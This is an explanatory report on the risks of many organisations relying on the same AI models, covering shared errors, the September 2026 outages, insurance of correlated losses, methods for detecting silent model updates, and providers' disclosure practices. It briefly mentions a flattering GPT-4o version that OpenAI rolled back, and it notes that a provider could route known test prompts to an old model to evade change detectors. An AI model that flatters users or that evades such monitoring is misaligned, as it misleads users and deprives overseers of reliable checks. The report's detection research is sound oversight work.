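The direction of a shared error also matters. The models in Spiro's study all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading recommendations from several language models and found that their shared error was too much optimism about prices. Traders who used different models to avoid following the crowd could still all end up buying.

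*Monoculture or Multiplicity* is more reassuring. It compared 50 language models, including leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but nearly everyone received a favourable decision from at least one of them. Rewording the prompt also changed some of the decisions made by a single model. The suppliers in the hiring example write their own system prompts, so their products would probably disagree about some applicants even though they call the same model.

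These findings conflict less with the hiring simulation than they first appear to. A person avoids being rejected everywhere if even one model accepts them, but that is less likely when each employer rejects three-quarters of applicants, as in the simulation. The person must also apply to an employer that uses the accepting model.

### What a second supplier protects against

All these studies compare models at a single point in time, so they measure shared errors, not the effects of updates. Different companies' models may have learned the same mistakes, but each company updates its own model on its own schedule. A second supplier therefore gives limited protection against a shared error and better protection against one provider's update. An employer that adds a second model still gets two low scores if every leading model undervalues the nurse's certificate, but an update to OpenAI's model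 doesn't change Anthropic's.

In the hiring example, one update moved 120 interviews a week to different people. If ten of the twenty employers had used a model from another provider, the update would have moved 60. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of releasing a harmful update in any month, independently of the other. With one provider, the chance that all twenty employers are affected in a given month is 5%. With ten employers on each of two providers, that chance falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least ten are affected rises to 9.75%. The average number of affected employers is one a month in both cases. Spreading employers across providers makes incidents smaller but more frequent, which is an improvement if the worst harm comes from all the employers being wrong at once.

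If a single employer's software averages the scores of two models, a ten-point shift in one moves the result by five points. If the employer instead keeps the second model in reserve, it has to know when to switch, and a silent update, unlike an outage, doesn't make that obvious. The reserve also costs money to test and maintain.

A second supplier gives much less protection if its model is the first supplier's model under another name. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,000 of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. Whatever the reason, a buyer who had chosen one as a check on the other would have gained almost nothing. The same is true of an employer that buys from two recruitment suppliers without knowing that both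 use the same model.

Two providers with different models may also run them on the same company's computers. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that Anthropic rented the entire Memphis site and that Google also has a computing deal with SpaceX. A company that keeps Grok as a backup for Anthropic's Claude therefore depends on SpaceX for part of the computing behind both.

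### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within a few hours of each other. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, which both drew on the companies' status pages.

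| Service | First errors (UTC) | Recovery (UTC) | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including its API | About 13:23 | By 16:16, though some models took longer than others | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok, including its API | 13:30 | After about three and a half hours for some services | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17; more errors later | A routing error |

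Claude and Grok failed within about seven minutes of each other. Grok's developer apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic, as a tenant of SpaceX in Memphis, could well have been one of them. Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. The timing and the tenancy are good circumstantial evidence that the two failures had a common cause, but neither company has confirmed it.

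A link to OpenAI looks weaker, because its problems began more than an hour later and the company gave a different explanation. CircleID notes that Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no fault, and its cloud service's incident history lists none for that day.

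A supplier that switched from Claude to Grok that morning would have moved from one failing service to another. Switching to OpenAI's API instead would probably have kept it working, because neither account lists that API among the affected services. The supplier might not have been able to tell in advance which backup would work, since Anthropic's customers don't normally learn which building handles their requests.

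Shared computers can also spread faults that are harder to notice than an outage, as happened when Anthropic's systems misrouted requests in 2025, but nobody has reported that the September incident changed any answers.

Two months later, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of such hidden links. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across entire industries because AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses. These weaknesses can come from common suppliers and infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that similar data and decision rules can make different systems fail in similar ways.

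### Why a shared model is hard to insure

An insurer relies on the same averaging as a company that spreads its work across suppliers. Suppose it covers 100 firms, each with a 5% chance of a £1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay £5 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will exceed £15 million in fewer than one year in 10,000, so an insurer with £15 million available can safely promise to pay.

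Now suppose that the correlation between claims is 0.3. This could happen if, in 30% of years, a single shared event determines whether all the firms claim or none do. In the other 70%, their claims are independent. The expected cost is still £5 million a year. But in 1.5% of years, or about one year in 67, all 100 firms claim and the insurer owes £100 million.

The insurer now needs £95 million beyond its expected claims, instead of £10 million, to be sure of paying. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, each firm's premium rises from about £58,000 to £126,000, before any expenses or profit. Each firm faces the same risk as before, so many may decide that insurance isn't worth the price.

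*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by checking the risk against six traditional conditions for private insurance. The loss should be random, the insurer should be able to estimate its likelihood and size, and one client's loss should be independent of another's. The largest possible loss should be limited, and an affordable premium should be enough to cover the risk. Clients should not cause the loss on purpose or become careless because they have cover.

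They find that the failure of a widely used model meets the first and last conditions, because nobody can predict the date and the clients don't control the provider. The likelihood can be partly estimated, because providers publish status pages and postmortems. The other three conditions fail because every client that uses the model is exposed at once, the largest possible loss grows with the number of users, and a premium high enough to cover that loss would be more than clients would pay.

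How independent the claims are depends on how insurers choose their clients. An insurer whose 100 clients used ten unrelated providers would face smaller clusters of claims. To arrange that, it would need to know which model each client uses, including models inside software bought from other companies, and many organisations couldn't provide that information.

### What insurers cover and exclude

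Leung and colleagues mapped 55 threats, such as invented answers and deepfake fraud, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material such as insurers' websites, regulatory filings and trade press.

| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear, because the policy neither covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
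| Expressly excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

The 243 combinations are an upper limit on express cover, because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing mentioned it. They did not examine signed contracts, which can exclude cover that the marketing appears to offer.

An individual company can buy cover for some AI mistakes. At least eight insurance products expressly cover *hallucinations*, which are false statements presented as fact in a model's output. Armilla, an insurance agency whose backers include insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of AI liability cover, and AIUC, a newer company, offers up to $50 million. A recruitment supplier with such a policy might recover its costs if its software falsely reported that an applicant had a criminal record.

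Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, called aiSure, since 2018. A software company guarantees to its customers that its AI will perform to a certain standard, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The best-known use is for *model drift*, in which a model gets worse because the world has changed since it was trained. For example, a model trained on job adverts written before a new nursing qualification existed may misjudge applicants who hold it.

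A provider's update differs from drift because the model changes, not the world. A broad performance guarantee might cover both, since the customer sees lower performance either way, but cover limited to drift might not include updates. A supplier that buys from an outside provider should ask whether the policy covers them before relying on it.

Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers losses accumulating across many clients from the same model failure. Each client may have a valid policy, but the insurer has no obvious way to pass on the combined losses. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss from one client but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many clients.

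Older policies often don't mention AI. If a nurse rejected by AI software sues the employer for discrimination, the employer's employment practices policy might cover the claim, even though the insurer didn't consider AI when it set the price. Insurers had a similar problem with computer attacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, they found that they could be liable for the damage under policies written for other purposes. Lloyd's then required its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

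Some insurers are now excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the managers of employee benefits. Leung and colleagues count 39 of the 55 threats they list as falling under Berkley's exclusion. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial are among the other insurers that have filed exclusions.

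An exclusion protects the insurer from correlated claims but leaves its clients with the loss. A company may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim, particularly if its software supplier added AI after the company last renewed its policy. Exclusions can also clarify what is covered, and a company that knows it has no cover can look for a specialist policy. Those policies still have limits, and their insurers also face correlated claims if many of their clients use one model.

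### Who could pay if everyone claimed at once?

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements that could carry some of the risk and list them in the order they expect them to develop.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's indemnity | The provider pays for certain legal claims against its customers | Mostly limited to claims over copyright and similar rights |
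| Second model supplier | Each client depends less on one provider | The second supplier must be able to take over in practice |
| Mutual insurer | Firms in one sector pay small losses together and buy cover for large ones | Members may all use the same model |
| Reinsurance pool | Insurers share claims that they trace to one provider | Hard to decide who belongs in the pool |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors lose money if a defined event happens | No agreed way to define the event |
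| Government guarantee | The state pays losses above a threshold | Needs political support, and may encourage carelessness |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all offer some indemnity in their terms, but none will accept open-ended liability for what customers do with its models. A provider that did would take on the correlated risk that insurers are trying to avoid.

The event that triggers a payout is harder to define for a change in a model's answers than for a storm. A catastrophe bond for hurricanes can pay when weather stations record wind above a set speed. For AI, Leung and colleagues suggest that a bond might pay when a provider has an outage, suspends a model or *rolls back* an update (restores the previous version).

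Past cases show that such a trigger could match losses poorly. OpenAI rolled back a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, so a bond tied to rollbacks might have paid out, although there is no public record of large business losses from that update. Later that year, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some customers' requests to the wrong servers for weeks. The service stayed up, so a bond tied to outages would have paid nothing, whatever those customers had lost. An update that changed the shortlists of twenty employers without anyone noticing wouldn't meet any of the three conditions.

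### The loss record

There is almost no public record of insured losses. Leung and colleagues found no published figures on how often clients claim under AI policies or how much insurers pay. Armilla and AIUC had sold their cover for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish aiSure's losses separately. Allianz, one of Europe's largest insurers, titled its publication on the subject *AI Risk: Rising fast, but losses still lag behind*.

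Incidents are better recorded than claims. A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly cover model drift, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three expressly cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may be offering cover where they expect few claims. Drift may also be causing harm that nobody reports, because a gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to notice than a fraudulent payment.

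Any record of losses from updates has the same difficulty, because a client can only claim for a loss it knows about. An employer whose new shortlists are slightly worse has no invoice to send to its insurer, and a nurse whom twenty employers rejected has no reason to connect the rejections. Even if she did, the employers' insurance would pay her only if she brought a successful claim. A low number of claims could therefore mean either that the risk is small or that it is large but people rarely detect it.

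More years of data would help insurers less with AI software than with cars or houses. An insurer can use last year's accidents to price this year's cover because drivers and roads change slowly. Five years of claims involving AI software would come from many model versions, most of which providers would have retired. Insurers could still use those claims to estimate how often providers make harmful changes, but the data would include very few events that affected many clients at once, and those events determine how much money the insurer needs.

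*AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), from the Swiss financial news site finews, reports that the Zurich and St. Gallen study also found AI risks becoming harder to price. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond first by capping total payouts for claims from one provider's failure, or by excluding such failures altogether. If a major provider's failure caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurers, Leung and colleagues would take that as evidence that the correlation is less serious than they think.

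## Can an organisation tell that its model has changed?

Suppose an update raises a screening model's error rate from 10% to 12%. An employer that has made 500 decisions since the update can expect about 60 errors instead of 50. But the count varies by chance, and its standard deviation (the typical size of the random swings) is √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7, so ten extra errors are about 1.5 standard deviations. An unchanged model would produce 60 or more errors in about 8% of batches this size. Among twenty employers whose model had not changed, one or two would see a jump that large.

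Together, the twenty employers have made 10,000 decisions. They would expect 1,000 errors but see about 1,200. The standard deviation of the total is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30, so the extra 200 errors are about 6.7 standard deviations. Chance would produce a jump that large less than once in a billion times.

Pooling also saves time. If each employer receives 100 applications a week, one employer alone would need about 20 weeks to see a difference of three standard deviations, while the twenty together would need one week. In 20 weeks the provider may well have changed the model again. Only one of the nine gaps between DeepSeek's releases under the name deepseek-chat lasted that long.

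This calculation assumes 10,000 different applicants. If the same 500 people applied to all twenty employers, and the shared model made the same mistake about each person at every employer, the 10,000 decisions would contain no more information than 500. The pooled result would fall back to 1.5 standard deviations. Real applicant pools overlap only partly, so the true figure lies somewhere in between.

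### Who could count the errors?

Nobody in the hiring example has both the pooled decisions and the right answers. The provider handles requests from every supplier but doesn't learn how the applicants turn out, and each employer sees only how the people it hired perform.

Even a provider with plenty of data can miss a change. When Claude Code got worse in March 2026, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the faults in its own use of the product or in its tests. An experiment that ran only on its internal servers made one of the bugs harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same build as the public.

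A deployer can work around the missing outcomes by keeping a set of cases with known answers and rerunning them at intervals, unless its contract restricts benchmarking. The set needs both people who should pass and people who should fail. If a supplier's set contained only qualified applicants, an update that passed everybody would get a perfect score. The first version of a well-known study of GPT-4 had this problem.

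### What the 2023 study of GPT-4 measured

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of the model and seemed to confirm this. OpenAI offered both snapshots by name, so the study measured how much two known versions differed. It did not test whether a customer could detect an unannounced update.

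One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, reasoning step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version mostly skipped the reasoning, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It answered that almost every number was not prime, which was true of half of them, so it got about half right. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

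The first version of the study had tested only primes. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-4's default guess had changed, which looked like a lost ability when only primes were tested. More broadly, the critique argues that a model's capabilities come mostly from the long, expensive first stage of training, while its behaviour depends heavily on cheaper training that providers repeat regularly. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a capability.

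The choice of numbers probably explains why the critique seems to conflict with the 84% that Chen and colleagues later reported. A model that always guessed "prime" would get only half of a balanced set right. The critique left out composites with any factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites of that size are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases. A balanced test set can therefore mislead if its cases of one kind are much easier than those met in real use.

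The programming results show that a change in behaviour can break a product that runs the model's code directly, even when the code itself has improved. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran correctly as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers were correct, compared with 52% in March.

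Researchers gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions and found that 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. Some answers also varied without an update. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

### Tracking log probabilities

Repeating such tests regularly costs money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper presents a test cheap enough to run every hour.

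The test uses *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return them for the most likely tokens. A probability of 50% has a log probability of about −0.7, and 5% has one of about −3. If the top token's probability falls from 61% to 57%, the reply will usually look the same, but the log probability will show the change.

The test has four steps:

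1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Do this several times, then repeat the whole exercise later.
2. For each token, average its log probability over the earlier responses and, separately, over the later ones. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so if a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Find the gap between the two averages for each token, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average the gaps. If a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and there are n tokens, the distance is S = (1/n) Σ|a_i − b_i|.
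4. Mix all the responses together, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate S again. Do this many times. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the *p-value*.

Suppose the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.50 and −3.00 last week and are −0.56, −1.38 and −3.12 this week. The gaps are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12, so their average, S, is 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. This *permutation test* is necessary because log probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, owing to factors such as rounding and server load.

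An arbitrary letter works because changes such as further training or quantisation typically affect all of a model's weights, and so alter its response to "x" as well as its responses to CVs.

To measure their method's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares the method with two alternatives. The accuracy score, AUC, is the chance that an altered model gets a higher distance than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

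| Method | What it sends | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x", for one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 | $146 |
| Multiple-choice test | 100 questions on abstract algebra | 0.878 | $332 |

The method's cost advantage is much clearer than its accuracy advantage over the multiple-choice test, because the margins of error for the two accuracy scores overlap. The costs are based on hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. Each hour's payment covers one response to each prompt, and the method needs several hours of responses to make a comparison.

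### What turned up at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a model served by a particular company, for more than four months in 2025. The endpoints belonged to ten companies, including OpenAI, xAI and several hosts of open models. Every hour the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x", and they compared each run of 24 responses with the next.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven companies. They counted a change only if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also greater than 1. A distance of 1 means that a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. They would not have counted smaller updates.

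Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. That is partly because most of the endpoints served open models, but the rate of change also differed between companies. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes between them in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven companies had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

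None of the companies the researchers asked confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are good evidence that something shifted, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was the weights, the software or the chips.

Many deployers can't use this test because many closed endpoints return no log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned them. A provider can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

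### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, B3IT, that uses only the text the model returns. It looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two different tokens are almost equally likely to begin the model's reply.

Chauvin and colleagues set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses among tokens, to zero or as low as the API allows. The model should then always choose the most probable token. But if "A" and "B" are tied for most probable, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the same prompt sometimes gives "A" and sometimes "B". A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and every reply becomes "A". They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect with a prompt that produces such a tie and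 nearly impossible with any other.

One test uses border inputs, which are prompts that can produce more than one answer from the same model. The tester finds them by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. The tester records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new replies to each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times. An unchanged model would repeat its answers like this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests, so if that happens, the model has probably changed.

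On a benchmark of altered models, B3IT scored an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. In a separate survey of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of them.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI confirmed one in its public change log, which shows that on 29 January it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. This is better evidence than the earlier field results had, because someone other than the researchers recorded the change. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token the model produced. This is a serious limitation now that many models reason before they answer.

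In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use simple text statistics, such as word counts and how positive the wording is, to detect whether a model has changed. They ask the model for thousands of short texts, such as fictional restaurant reviews, and repeat the request later. A *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* then finds the largest gap between the earlier and later distributions of a statistic. If 40% of the earlier reviews but 55% of the later ones have fewer than 100 words, and no other cutoff gives a bigger difference, the gap is 0.15. The larger the gap and the more texts compared, the less likely the gap is to be due to chance.

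Word count was one of the best measures. With 11,000 texts in each collection, it almost always distinguished two collections when one had 3% more texts from a newer OpenAI model than the other, but never when the difference was 2%. The OpenAI models in the study are old, and generating thousands of texts for every check takes time and money.

The same approach can reveal a hidden instruction. Dima and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3 that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", but also to ignore that statement. The individual book reviews it wrote looked normal, but across 3,000 of them the average score for positive wording fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Telling the model it was the happiest ever also lowered the score, to 0.48. A supplier could apply the same test to the explanations its model writes for applicants' scores, but it would need to use the same CVs each time, because a different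 mix of applicants could also shift the average.

Other tests convert replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compare the replies with an earlier set. In controlled trials, they detected a new model version, quantisation and different serving software at the next check. A change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

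The researchers also compared companies that served the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025 the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while the one run by the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm at nearly every check. In December the host Parasail confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to another company's hardware after a machine failed. That alarm correctly detected a change in the replies, although Parasail hadn't replaced the model.

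Some tests are for customers who suspect that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly prompts a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. If the customer already has stored results from a trusted source of the same model, a check takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The stored results need a date, because an update by the provider would also change the trusted source.

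A reseller can trigger this test without substituting anything. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to a model's settings triggered it for some models. *API-TAIL* (2026) also warns that an honest host's choice of temperature, system prompt or software can look like substitution. Its method allows for some of that variation but requires a copy of the model's weights. The test for quantised substitutes in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also requires a trusted copy of the model. Neither method would help a deployer whose provider keeps the weights private.

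### OpenAI's own change signal

The provider could tell customers when something has changed. OpenAI's older API returns a code called system_fingerprint with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of a change.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Four of the six names were pinned snapshots, and these returned between 37 and 163 different codes each.

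New codes appear too often for a deployer to investigate each one. A new code also doesn't show that the answers changed, since it may mean only that a different group of servers handled the request. Still, a customer could have used the codes to work out which snapshot the alias gpt-4o pointed to, because the alias shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI now marks the code field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

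Outside tests don't depend on a signal like this, but a provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of prompts can detect a change if the provider has tuned its new model to pass them. For most deployers, deliberate concealment is a smaller worry than routine updates, which nobody has tried to disguise.

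### From a changed model to a worse decision

A deployer cannot tell from an alarm in any of these tests whether its decisions are now worse. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which might not change any applicant's score, and it would raise the same alarm for a new model that misjudges nurses.

Decisions can also get worse without triggering an alarm. In August 2025, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A test that sent one request an hour would have reached those servers about once every five days, so it would probably have missed the fault. If a router sends simple questions to a small model and long CVs to a large one, a test that sends only the letter "x" would also miss an update to the large one.

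In a real case from the 2023 study of GPT-4, far more answers changed than could be inferred from the accuracy scores. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions from an American medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% in March 2023 to 82.4% in June, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, if the other 4% went from wrong to right.

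Hiring has no answer key, unlike the exam. An employer can still find out which applicants an update affects by running stored CVs through the new version and comparing the shortlists. In the hiring example, the update replaced six of the 30 people on each employer's shortlist, so a reviewer would need to read only twelve CVs, from the six people removed and the six added. The reviewer would not be told which version had chosen whom.

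Suppose an update replaces six people on an employer's shortlist, and a reviewer who compares each dropped applicant with a replacement prefers the dropped applicant in four of the six pairs. That is weak evidence that the update made the shortlist worse, because six coin tosses would give four or more heads about a third of the time. If reviewers at twenty employers affected by the same update found the same proportion among different applicants, they would prefer the dropped applicant in 80 of 120 pairs. Chance would produce a result at least that high less than once in 1,000 times, but someone would have to collect the results from all twenty employers.

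## What are customers told about changes, and what does the law require?

A supplier of CV-screening software that knows when its provider updated a model can rerun the previous week's CVs and see which applicants' results change. Without the date, it has to keep testing for changes and may check the wrong week. Providers publish a lot about their models, mostly on launches and retirements, and few laws require them to tell customers about changes in between.

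### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which awards points for what companies disclose about hosted models after release. They scored nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety tests. They used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, because customers and outside researchers have access to little else.

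The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI got the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere was scored out of 35 because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. It got 22, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's.

These totals are a rough guide, and the answers to individual questions are more useful. A yes-or-no question is worth one point, while a question with a numerical answer, such as how many days' notice customers get, is worth up to three. A provider can therefore gain more points from a longer notice period than from letting outsiders verify which model it serves.

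| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 |
| Points out safety-related changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1, in part |
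| Lets an outsider verify that the served model is the one it tested | 0 |

Three or four of the nine providers document changes in behaviour (the paper gives both figures). Either way, most of them announce new models more reliably than changes to old ones.

Outsiders can't connect test results to the model they use if the developer doesn't identify the version it tested. For GPT-5, OpenAI published a forty-page *system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, with detailed scores for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the system card which snapshot it tested.

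Anthropic comes closest to linking its test results to the version customers use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. However, some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers also have to trust that the model name in an API response matches the weights, system prompt and filters that produced the response.

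For a recruitment supplier, missing changelog entries probably matter more than the lack of proof of which snapshot it is using. The supplier can take the provider's word about the snapshot, but it can't respond to a change that nobody has recorded.

One author assigned the scores, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported each one. The second author didn't score the providers separately, so we don't know how often two people would disagree. Part of Meta's API was behind a waiting list, so Meta's score may be low partly because outsiders could see less. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score shows a lack of public disclosure, not misconduct. A provider may also tell its largest customers things in private that the scorecard cannot capture.

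The host scores are less informative. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it served each model.

### May customers test for themselves?

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that may discourage outside benchmarking. Cohere explicitly bans using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking.

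A supplier that reruns its own CVs isn't building a rival model, so a rule against competing products probably doesn't stop it. A research group that publishes comparisons of many providers has more reason to worry. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a small customer that checks its own results.

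Cohere has one of the highest scores for disclosure and the strictest wording on testing, so its customers may get good documentation but have less freedom to check it.

### How much notice comes before a retirement?

OpenAI promises the longest notice of the three largest American providers. Its deprecation policy sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised ones, such as coding models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, in which case it promises as much notice as is reasonably possible.

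Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. When Google retires a model, it often sends requests for that model to a newer one.

| Provider | Recent retirement or redirection | Notice | What happens to old requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 6 months | They fail |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 3 months | They fail |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days | They fail |
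| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | They fail |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the changelog | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both appear to be generally available models, so their three months looks short compared with OpenAI's own minimum. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its list of retirements.

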